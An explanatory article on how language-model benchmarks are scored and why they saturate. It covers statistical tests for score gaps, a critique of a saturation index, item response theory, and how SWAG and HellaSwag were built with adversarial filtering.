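# Benchmark saturation and the move from HellaSwag to GPQA and SWE-bench

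## What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare AI models. The models discussed here are language models, which assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text and write by choosing one token after another. In 2018 and 2019, researchers tested these models by asking them to choose the sensible ending to a short description of everyday life. By the end of 2023, they had turned to doctoral-level science questions and fixing bugs in real software. They changed tests mainly because the older ones were saturated, meaning that the top models scored so close to the maximum that the results no longer separated them.

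Benchmark percentages are less simple than they look, and readers need to know what they mean to judge what the field gained by moving from HellaSwag to GPQA and SWE-bench.

### The parts of a benchmark

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and divided each into a phenomenon that its makers want to measure, a task that stands in for the phenomenon, and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve short word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the answer key. Each question or problem in a benchmark is an item, and accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right. The makers could have written many other items for the same purpose, so accuracy is an estimate from a sample of possible items.

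Chance level is the score expected from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. Developers normally publish the raw percentage, which makes a weak model look better than it is because it includes lucky guesses. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a common correction. If y is the score and b the chance level, both as fractions, the rescaled score is (y − b) / (1 − b), with negative results set to zero. A model that scores 40% on a four-option test gets (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

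A human baseline is the score that people earn on the same items, and it depends heavily on who is tested. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the exam-style test MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* and found that crowd workers hired online got 34.5% of it right. They estimated that experts would get about 89.8%, using the marks of real exam-takers at the 95th percentile where available and educated guesses elsewhere. A model at 60% is well above the first baseline and well below the second. The baseline also depends on how people's answers are combined. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) gave each item to five crowd workers and took the majority answer, which is usually more accurate than a typical worker answering alone. Only 32.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with people.

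Benchmark makers often divide the items into three splits. Developers train the model on the training split, use the validation split to choose between versions and settings, and keep the test split for the final score, so that the score comes from items that weren't used to build the model. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) divides its 113,000 items into roughly 73,000 for training, 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. MMLU has almost nothing to train on, with only five example questions per subject alongside 1,540 validation items and 14,079 test items.

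Some benchmark makers keep the test answers private, so outsiders tend to report validation scores instead. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running these tests, uses HellaSwag's validation split for this reason. A HellaSwag score in a model announcement may therefore come from items whose answers anyone can download.

### Two ways to score a multiple-choice item

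The following item is invented, in the style of HellaSwag. The context is "Priya fills the kettle and puts it on the stove. When it starts to whistle, she", and the model has to pick the ending. The probabilities in the table are also invented, and for simplicity each word counts as one token.

| Option | Ending | Tokens | Log-probability of ending | Log-probability per token | Probability of the letter |
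|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | drives off | 2 | −7.6 | −3.8 | 0.11 |
| B | folds the kettle into a small drawer | 7 | −24.5 | −3.5 | 0.13 |
| C | pours the water over the tea leaves | 7 | −8.4 | −1.2 | 0.68 |
| D | paints the stove with cold soup | 6 | −25.2 | −4.2 | 0.08 |

The older method compares the probabilities of the endings themselves. Researchers call it cloze scoring, after the fill-in-the-gap exercise. The tester feeds the model the context followed by one ending, reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of that ending, and adds up the logarithms:

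log P(ending | context) = Σ log P(token | context and the earlier tokens of the ending)

The tester does this once per ending, and the ending with the highest total counts as the model's answer. The model is given only one ending at a time, so the order of the endings cannot affect the result, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out.

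The raw total favors short endings because every extra token lowers it. In the table, "drives off" beats the ending about tea, at about five chances in 10,000 against two, simply because it is shorter. Testers therefore divide by length, in tokens or in characters, and C then wins easily. A second flaw is harder to remove. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes how cloze scoring mixes up how likely a phrase is as the answer with how likely it is as ordinary English. One remedy is to divide the ending's probability by the probability that the model gives the same words without the question.

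In the other method, the tester shows the model the context and all four endings, labelled A to D, adds the word "Answer:", and compares the probabilities of the four letters. In the table, the model answers C with probability 0.68. This method lets the model compare the options, which is necessary if one of them is "none of the above". But the model also has to connect each letter with its ending, which weak models cannot do. Gu and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through its training. Its lettered MMLU score stayed at chance until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score had begun to improve well before that.

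A tester can also have the model write out its answer. This is the only option for most commercial models, because outsiders have no access to their probabilities, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) notes. *Global PIQA* (2025) uses cloze scoring for models with only general training and written answers for models further trained to follow instructions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, has the model reason first and finish with a line such as "Answer: C", which a program extracts. A reply in any other form scores zero. Under this rule, a few weak models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test on which random guessing would average 25%. Those scores reflect formatting errors at least as much as poor scientific ability.

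The choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of model. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, scored 22 models both ways, with no worked examples in the prompt. On HellaSwag the models averaged 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by the probability of the ending. On MMLU they did better by letter, averaging 63.6% against 40.1%. The researchers attribute this to models being trained to predict how texts continue, which suits cloze scoring on a test of continuations, while exam questions often make sense only with the options side by side. But when Gu and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt, the stronger models' letter scores on HellaSwag caught up with their cloze scores.

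They also found that both methods were used under the same test name. Meta reported a score of 78.6% for its Llama 3 8B model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, while a public leaderboard listed 60.2%. Both scores were labeled "25-shot ARC-Challenge", but Meta had scored by letter and the leaderboard by cloze.

Changing the test set-up can change models' rankings as well as their scores. Qian and colleagues tested six small Norwegian models under two set-ups, each combining commonly used options, and got largely opposite rankings (a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 is an exact reversal). The set-ups differed in several ways at once, so the switch between cloze and letter formats explains only part of the change.

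### Grading by running code

When a model writes software, the tester can run it. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) give a model a whole codebase and the text of an issue, typically a bug report or feature request. The model edits the files, and the tester applies the edit and runs automated tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two kinds of tests. Some fail on the original code and pass once the human developers' fix is in place, so they check that the edit solves the problem. Others pass both before and after that fix, so they check that the edit has not broken anything else. An issue counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of issues resolved.

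Unlike in multiple choice, guessing earns practically nothing, so there is no 25% chance score to subtract. The model has no list of options to pick from, and it may solve the problem quite differently from the gold patch, which is the change that the human developers made. However, the score is only as reliable as the tests. For a human baseline, OpenAI gave only its expectation that a typical engineer would resolve fewer than 100% of the items.

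A SWE-bench score also depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it read files, run commands and retry. OpenAI noted that on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-item subset, GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of issues with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

### Training for the test, or a few examples

Developers can prepare models for the same benchmark in very different ways. In fine-tuning, they take a model already trained on general text and change its parameters by training it further on the benchmark's training split, which often has thousands of items or more. In few-shot testing, they leave the parameters unchanged and put some solved items in the prompt before the question. A test with one solved item is called one-shot, and a test with only an instruction is called zero-shot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, popularized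 the few-shot approach.

Models have been tested on HellaSwag both with fine-tuning and with few-shot prompting. In 2019, Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned models on its training split before testing them. A year later, GPT-3 scored 79.3% with only some examples in its prompt, while the best fine-tuned model at the time, ALUM, scored 85.6%. Fine-tuning can teach a model accidental patterns that the right answers in a dataset share, a risk that *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* raises about fine-tuning in general. ALUM's higher score therefore doesn't show that it understood everyday situations better than GPT-3. A fine-tuned score shows how well a model can learn one dataset, while a few-shot score is closer to what the model already had from general training.

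In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) collected the scores that developers had reported and found fine-tuned and prompted HellaSwag results side by side. They warned that even among prompted results, the details of the prompt could move a model's score on a single task from 30% to 80%.

Developers of leading models have since largely stopped fine-tuning them on the benchmark, but reported scores for the same model still differ. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to test settings but could not trace it further, because testers often don't publish their prompts and settings.

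### Contamination and validity

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or their answers, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall answers it was supposed to work out, and its score then overstates its ability. OpenAI tried to remove benchmark items from GPT-3's training data, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that a bug left some in and that retraining the model would have cost too much.

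Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability that the test's makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle large numbers. Only 53.4% of the papers in their review offered any evidence of construct validity.

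Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts some other performance, whether on a different test, by a later model or in real work. A test can have predictive validity without construct validity. If larger and better-trained models do better at almost everything, even a badly designed test may rank them in order of how useful they later prove to be.

### The tests in order

Six benchmarks mark the path from everyday sentences to software repair.

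- SWAG (2018): choose which of four endings completes the next caption of a video.
- HellaSwag (2019): choose the right ending for a longer video description or a passage from a how-to article.
- MMLU (2020): answer four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
- SWE-bench (2023): edit a real codebase so as to resolve an issue that a user reported.
- GPQA (2023): answer multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, at what Epoch AI describes as PhD level.
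- SWE-bench Verified (2024): do the SWE-bench job on 500 items that software developers checked by hand.

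## What saturation means and how it is measured

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close for a statistical test to distinguish and are near the benchmark's empirical ceiling, the highest score that models seem able to reach on it. The definition sets no particular score, and the ceiling may be below 100% because even a very capable model loses some points to wrong answer keys and broken tests.

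Saturation is always relative to a particular group of models at a particular time. A benchmark that cannot separate the five best models of 2026 may still show clearly that all of them are better than a small model that runs on a phone. It has lost discriminative power only among the strongest models, meaning that it can no longer show reliable differences between them.

### Stagnation, human level and mastery

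Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated when the top models score alike but well below the ceiling. One of their examples is LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly add new questions, where the five best models were within 1.1 points of each other at about 79%. Stagnation can end because better models still have room to score higher, which they don't on a saturated benchmark. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides with the same title as the paper, give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, where models bunched together below the ceiling and a breakthrough in model design could separate them again.

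It is often hard to tell whether a benchmark has reached its ceiling, because nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) examines question-answering tests, such as Natural Questions and QuAC, on which the top models' scores cluster well below 100%. Majumdar argues that this is because many of the questions are ambiguous. No model can reach 100% if the questions do not settle which answers the key expects. If this explanation is right, these tests are saturated at a low ceiling, and better models will not raise the top scores. The mathematics tests in the same comparison fit the explanation, since their answers are fully determined and every highly saturated one had a near-perfect top score. But scores clustered at 70% could reflect either the models' limits or ambiguous questions, and only checking the questions can show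 which.

Models can outscore human experts on a benchmark before it is saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists scores that developers had published by August 2026. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.1% and Inkling scored 87.2%. Both scores are above the average for human experts who have taken the test, but the 6.9-point gap between them is too large to attribute to chance, so the test could still separate strong models.

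Saturation also does not prove that models have mastered the task, because a model can score near the top partly because of the test's flaws. *HellaSwag* has items with no good ending among the four options, and *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) points out that a model earns credit on these for avoiding the worst endings. Grammatical errors in the wrong options can also make an item easier by making those options less probable. On a sound test, saturation may simply mean that models can now do the task. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation on a flawed benchmark the worst case, because people may treat the question of whether models have the ability as settled.

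### How large a gap has to be

A benchmark score is an estimate, so the first step in measuring saturation is to work out how far off the score could be. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions.

Suppose a model answers a share s of the items correctly. Each item contributes 1 or 0, and the variance of such a result is s(1 − s). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool, is the square root:

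SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

When two models' scores are compared as separate estimates, their variances add up:

SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

By convention, a gap between two models' scores is statistically significant at the 95% level if it is larger than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. Two equally good models would show a gap that large only about one time in twenty. HellaSwag has 10,042 validation items, so for scores near 95%, the standard error of one score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,042) = 0.0022, or 0.22 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is 0.31 points, so a gap must be larger than about 0.6 points to be significant. The table gives the same calculation for the two newer benchmarks. Its last column applies to models compared item by item, which the next part explains.

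| Benchmark | Items | Scores near | SE of one score (points) | Smallest significant gap, separate scores | Typical smallest significant gap, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 95% | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 95% | 1.55 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80% | 1.79 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench are harder than HellaSwag, but they have far fewer items, so they measure small differences much less precisely. On GPQA Diamond, 4.3 points is eight or nine questions. A two-point lead on either of the newer benchmarks is weak evidence that one model is better, whereas a two-point lead on HellaSwag is well outside sampling error.

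Even these thresholds can be too small, because the formula assumes that the items are independent, and often they are not. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was about three times larger. SWE-bench Verified takes many of its issues from the same software projects, so its standard error may also be underestimated. Prompts, settings and graders add further error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical testing pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) notes that only 16% of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare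 results.

### Comparing models item by item

Two models that take the same test face the same hard and easy items, and a comparison can use this. Suppose that model A resolves 80% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and model B resolves 76%. As two separate percentages, they are too close to call. Now suppose that the detailed results show 50 issues that only A resolved and 30 that only B resolved. The models had the same result on the other 420 issues, so those issues give no reason to prefer either one. The standard error of the difference then depends on how often the models disagree:

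SE = √( (0.16 − 0.04²) / 500 ) = 0.018

Here 0.16 is the share of issues on which the two models disagree, and 0.04 is the gap between their scores. The threshold falls to 3.5 points, so A's four-point lead becomes statistically significant.

Statisticians call this a paired comparison. In Miller's general formula, the gain depends on the correlation ρ between the two models' results:

SE paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B )

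If two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error of their difference equals the standard error of a single score, which is smaller than the unpaired figure by a factor of √2. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared large numbers of model pairs and found that this is roughly true on many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The last column of the table uses Wang's rule of thumb.

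Testers can reduce the error further by running each item several times. Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, and Wang found that this usually contributes more error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, two models scoring near 50% on one run each must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be statistically significant. A paired comparison lowers that to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same model. The unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. Pairing gave a gap of 1.7 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance, and averaging over five successive versions of each model raised it to 3.5.

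Two models that look tied on a leaderboard may differ measurably in a paired comparison of their results on each item. But developers who announce a new model usually publish only its total score, so most judgements about saturation have to rely on totals.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn these ideas into a number. They take the five best scores on a benchmark and divide the gap between first and fifth place by the standard error of that gap:

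R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

They then compute

index = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models have equal scores, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the error, the index falls towards 0. The researchers call saturation "very high" from 0.9, "high" from 0.7, "moderate" from 0.3, "low" from 0.01 and "very low" below that.

The researchers replace the number of items, n, in the standard formula with its square root. HellaSwag's 10,042 items therefore count as 100, which raises the smallest significant gap at scores near 95% from 0.6 points to about 6. The threshold rises from 4.3 points to 16 for GPQA Diamond, and from 5 to 23 for SWE-bench Verified. The researchers use the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n, the largest would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count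 as saturated.

The square root inflates the error most on the largest tests, which is hard to defend statistically because a larger test really does measure more precisely. A better, practical argument for it is that leaderboards mix results from different prompts and settings, which causes errors that do not shrink as a test gets longer. HellaSwag scores can move by tens of points with the scoring method alone, so a lead of 0.6 points between two laboratories that tested their own models is not trustworthy. But an added error of fixed size would represent this variation more directly, because the square root inflates the error on large tests even when their set-ups do not vary.

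With the full n, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks in the study stay in the same category. The next table gives the recalculated index for the paper's five worked examples. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench has programming problems, TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam has difficult questions by experts in many fields.

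| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | R | Index as published | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 (high) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.001 (very low) |
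| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 (low) | under 0.001 (very low) |

All five benchmarks change category between the two versions. Akhtar and colleagues say that most changes are between neighboring categories, but MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each drop by three. The order of the benchmarks is much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions across the whole study. The index is therefore a reasonable way to judge which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but a poor way to count how many are saturated.

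The category limits also do not match the definition. A gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, gives an index of exp(−3.84), or about 0.02, which falls in the "low" category. To reach "high", R must be below about 0.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, the first and fifth models are 1.23 standard errors apart by the paper's own estimate, which makes them statistically indistinguishable. Yet the researchers describe the benchmark as having strong discriminative power.

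The square root makes it easier for a benchmark to count as highly saturated, and the strict limit of 0.6 makes it harder. For scores based on about 116 items, the two effects cancel out, and "high" means roughly that a standard 95% test would find no significant difference between the scores. On larger benchmarks, the square root has the greater effect. LiveCodeBench's 3.9-point gap is significant by the standard formula, which requires only about 2.7 points for 1,000 items, but the index still classes the benchmark as highly saturated.

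Using the full n with the same categories would not fix this. Five models of equal ability would rarely get the same score, and sorting them by score puts the luckiest first and the unluckiest last. If their errors were independent, the average gap from first to fifth would be about 1.6 standard errors, and their scores would count as "high" saturation only about one time in forty. The categories give sensible-looking results only because the square root has already inflated the error.

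Another problem is that the index leaves out the second half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues take the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top model always counts as being at the ceiling. LiveBench gets an index of 0.99 at a score of 79%, although they describe it as stagnated. They list the top five scores on GPQA Diamond as 82.9% to 87.7%, for which the formula gives about 0.80, or "high". (They enter 564 items for this benchmark; with the correct 198, the index is 0.88, in the same category.) By August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 94.1%, so the earlier models had not been at the ceiling. Some of the other benchmarks that the study counts as highly saturated may also have had room for higher scores.

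### Why easy items stop being informative

The standard error shrinks as scores approach 100%, so it may seem odd that tests get worse at separating models there. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of human examinations, explains why. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes how researchers apply it to AI, with language models as the test takers. In a common version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

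P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has an even chance of success. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability.

Suppose two models differ in ability by half a unit on an item with a = 1. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of success, the stronger has about 62%, a gap of 12 points. If the weaker model has a 98% chance, the stronger has 98.8%, a gap of only 0.8 points. The gap is about 16 times smaller at 98% than at 50%, but the sampling error is only about 3.6 times smaller, so the difference between the models is much harder to distinguish from sampling error.

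Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which is how much one answer narrows down the estimate of a model's ability. It is the square of the rate at which P changes with ability, divided by the variance of the answer. The rate is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so

information = a²P(1 − P)

When a model has an even chance of answering an item correctly (P = 0.5), the product P(1 − P) is 0.25. At P = 0.98, it is 0.0196, about 13 times lower, so a tester would need about 13 such easy items to learn as much as from one item at P = 0.5. Items that nearly every model fails are just as uninformative, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes in its account of the formula.

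A large number of items can partly make up for how little information each easy item provides. If a model had a 95% chance of answering each HellaSwag item correctly, each item would carry about a fifth of the maximum information, and all 10,042 together would provide as much as about 1,900 items with a 50% chance. But real benchmarks mix items that all leading models pass with a few that they all fail, sometimes because the answer key is wrong, and neither kind helps distinguish those models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) finds that HellaSwag items are most informative when their difficulty is close to the ability of the model taking the test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) assembled 5,255 items and found that many contributed little information about a given model, because nearly every model passed or failed them.

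An item's usefulness depends on which models are tested. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the answers of 18 models on 29 datasets. HellaSwag was then among the three best datasets for telling the strongest models apart, while SNLI and MNLI, two older tests of whether one sentence follows from another, already seemed saturated. HellaSwag later became saturated as models improved, though its items stayed the same.

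High discrimination has a drawback for the same reason. An item with a high value of *a* separates models very well near its own difficulty, but as models improve past that point, P quickly rises to nearly 1 and the item stops separating them. Epoch AI fits curves of the same shape to whole benchmarks, relating a model's score on each to its general capability. A steep curve suggests that a small improvement in models will saturate the benchmark, while a shallow one can separate models over a wider range of capability.

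Item response theory has limits for AI tests. The version above assumes that a more able model has a better chance on every item, but different models do better on different kinds of items. Estimates for individual items are also unreliable. Wang argues that when models give different answers on different runs, a few questions cannot give a dependable signal. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that the share of items with almost no information is largest for the weakest and strongest models, but that much of this effect goes away when the calculation allows for uncertainty about each item's difficulty. A test tells the most about models that get a middling share of it right, and this general result is safer than any precise figure for one item.

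### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues used their index to study which benchmarks saturate. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and current leaderboards. They then added others from highly cited papers and from searches for underrepresented types. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of the final 60 benchmarks, all text-based.

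Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The categories depend heavily on the square root of n, so the figure of about half applies to this index and can't be generalized to all AI benchmarks.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts the index from all the recorded properties at once. Age and number of items were the most consistent predictors, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so. They found no reliable effect from keeping test sets private, using open-ended answers instead of multiple choice, or basing items on a template. The model explained about 88% of the variation in the index across the 60 benchmarks used to build it, but it may do worse on new ones.

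The effect of size is partly built into the index. The formula for the standard error includes the number of items, so adding items lowers the index even if the models' scores stay the same. GPQA Diamond's top five scores give an index of 0.88 with 198 items, but would give about 0.40 with 10,000. The study's finding nearly restates the fact that larger tests can detect smaller differences. It does not show that models take longer to converge on large benchmarks.

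The evidence that age predicts saturation is weaker than its place among the steadiest predictors suggests. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, and Ulurmak and Kurban treat it as suggestive. They attribute it to developers continually optimizing against a fixed target, which gradually brings the leading models' scores together. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Older benchmarks also tend to be easier because their makers designed them for weaker models.

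The result on private test sets is weaker still. Many benchmark makers hide their answers to prevent contamination, but the study found similar saturation among private and public tests. The researchers conclude that secrecy alone gives no lasting protection. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show whether hiding answers delays saturation. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a simple count would have put the probability of that result arising by chance at about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

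The comparison of answer formats is better, with 28 multiple-choice or similar benchmarks and 31 open-ended ones of similar age. Even so, the study could reliably detect only a difference of more than 35 percentage points between the two groups' shares of saturated benchmarks. It gives good reason to doubt that open-ended answers prevent saturation, but it could have missed a moderate benefit.

English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also older, averaging 48.9 months against 32.9, and Akhtar and colleagues attribute the difference in saturation to age. Age also complicates one of the paper's main positive findings, that benchmarks curated by experts resist saturation better than those written by crowd workers, because the expert-made tests in the sample were generally newer. The researchers report that expert-made tests were also less saturated than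 others of comparable age, and they cite ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as expert-made tests that had stayed unsaturated for years. But they accept that age remains a confounding factor. GPQA Diamond, which experts also wrote, was highly saturated by their index about two years after its release.

Any study of leaderboards is also limited by which scores developers publish. Agarwal and Jain found that the developers of the four frontier models they examined no longer published scores on MMLU or MATH-500. Once developers stop reporting a saturated test, its leaderboard fills up with older or weaker models, whose scores may be further apart than those of the current best. The index could then fall, making the benchmark appear to recover even though the leading models would still be tied on it.

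## How HellaSwag was built and overtaken

In August 2018 Zellers and colleagues published SWAG, the test that HellaSwag replaced within a year. Each item gives the model one caption from a video and the opening words of the next, and the model chooses which of four endings follows. In one item a woman sits at a piano on a stage, and the right ending, taken from the real caption, is that she sets her fingers on the keys. The captions came from ActivityNet, a collection of described YouTube clips, and from descriptions of movie scenes. People got 88% of the items right, while the best model the researchers tried got 59.2%.

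That gap closed in about two months. In October 2018 Google introduced BERT, a language model trained on Wikipedia and books, and *BERT* (2018) reports a SWAG score of 86.3% after fine-tuning. The human figure came from only 100 items, which gives it a standard error of about three points, so as far as the data could show, BERT and people were already tied. A New York Times headline announced a machine that could finish your sentence. The subtitle of the HellaSwag paper turned the headline into a question: *Can a Machine Really Finish Your Sentence?*

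### What BERT learned from SWAG

Zellers and colleagues suspected that BERT had learned about the dataset rather than about everyday life, so they fine-tuned and tested it again on altered versions of SWAG. When they removed the context and left only the four possible endings, its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they kept the context but shuffled the words in each ending, it fell by less than ten points. With both changes, BERT still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on the original questions.

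The researchers concluded that BERT was mostly detecting the style of machine-written text. People had written SWAG's right endings and a language model had written nearly all the wrong ones, so a model could do well by picking the ending that seemed human-written.

Some of the 74.8% may be legitimate, because certain endings are absurd in any context (the SWAG paper's example is riding a horse using a hose). The researchers also trained a fresh BERT on each damaged version, so the 60.4% measures how well a model can do from word choice alone, which isn't necessarily what the original BERT relied on. But other results also suggest that BERT was learning patterns in the dataset rather than using common sense. It needed more than 16,000 training items to approach human accuracy on SWAG, which is odd if it already had the common sense and only had to learn the format. When the researchers trained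 it on SWAG and tested it on passages from how-to articles, it scored 28%, barely above chance, although they had chosen those passages to be hard for BERT.

Zellers and colleagues traced the stylistic clues to the model that had written SWAG's wrong endings, a small LSTM, an older type of neural network. SWAG had screened that model's output with simple classifiers that looked at features such as length and common words. When they repeated the screening with BERT as the classifier, BERT still picked out the human ending about 75% of the time, however often they swapped in new wrong endings. When GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, wrote the wrong endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

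### Adversarial filtering, step by step

The screening procedure is called adversarial filtering. Zellers and colleagues had devised it for SWAG because people wrote the wrong answers in earlier datasets, and people leave patterns too. For HellaSwag they kept the procedure but upgraded both models, using GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, to detect them.

1. GPT, fine-tuned on the source texts, writes a pool of endings for each context. (For SWAG, the pool had 1,023 endings per context.) The researchers assign each context some wrong endings from the pool, nine for a video caption and five for a how-to article.
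2. They split the contexts at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of BERT-Large on the 80% to tell the human ending from the machine-written ones. This copy is the discriminator.
4. They run the discriminator on the other 20%. Where it rates a wrong ending below the true one, they can replace that ending with another from the pool that it finds more convincing.
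5. They draw a new random split and repeat from step 2 until the discriminator's accuracy stops falling.
6. Crowd workers read the surviving endings, and the researchers replace any wrong ending that people find realistic.

Because the split changes every round, a wrong ending has to get past discriminators trained on different parts of the data. The SWAG paper defines the goal formally. For a dataset of N items and a given type of model, let

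I = (1/N) Σ L(model trained on every item except i, item i)

where L is the model's error on item i. The dataset is adversarial for that type of model if I is high, meaning that the model tends to fail on an item even after learning from all the others. Searching every combination of endings for the highest I is impractical, and the filtering loop is a shortcut.

In some rounds of the filtering loop, BERT-Large failed to learn anything and scored about 25%, the same score that successful filtering would produce. The researchers left the endings unchanged in those rounds.

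### Two sources and a "Goldilocks" length

For HellaSwag, the researchers kept the ActivityNet captions, dropped the movie scenes and added WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. They collected 80,000 WikiHow passages on subjects ranging from making an origami owl to surviving a bank robbery. Each context has up to three sentences.

Longer endings made the correct answer easier to pick for both BERT and people. On WikiHow, the researchers ran the filter with endings of one, two and three sentences. BERT's accuracy began between 70% and 90% in each case and settled at about 35%, 40% and 50%, respectively. Longer endings gave GPT more chances to make a mistake that BERT or a person could detect. After filtering but before any human checks, BERT scored 25.5% and people 60% on ActivityNet's video captions, where endings averaged 13 tokens. On WikiHow, with two-sentence endings averaging 41 tokens,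 BERT scored 41.1% and people 93.5%.

Zellers and colleagues called the useful range a "Goldilocks" zone, in which people notice that an ending is nonsense and the best available models don't. They chose two-sentence endings for WikiHow. The ActivityNet items needed several rounds of checking. Workers saw the true ending among five machine-written ones, and the researchers replaced the machine-written endings that looked realistic. This raised human accuracy to 94%. It also made the items easier for BERT, because some of the endings that had fooled it were good endings. BERT scored 51.7% on the finished ActivityNet test items, about twice its score before the checks.

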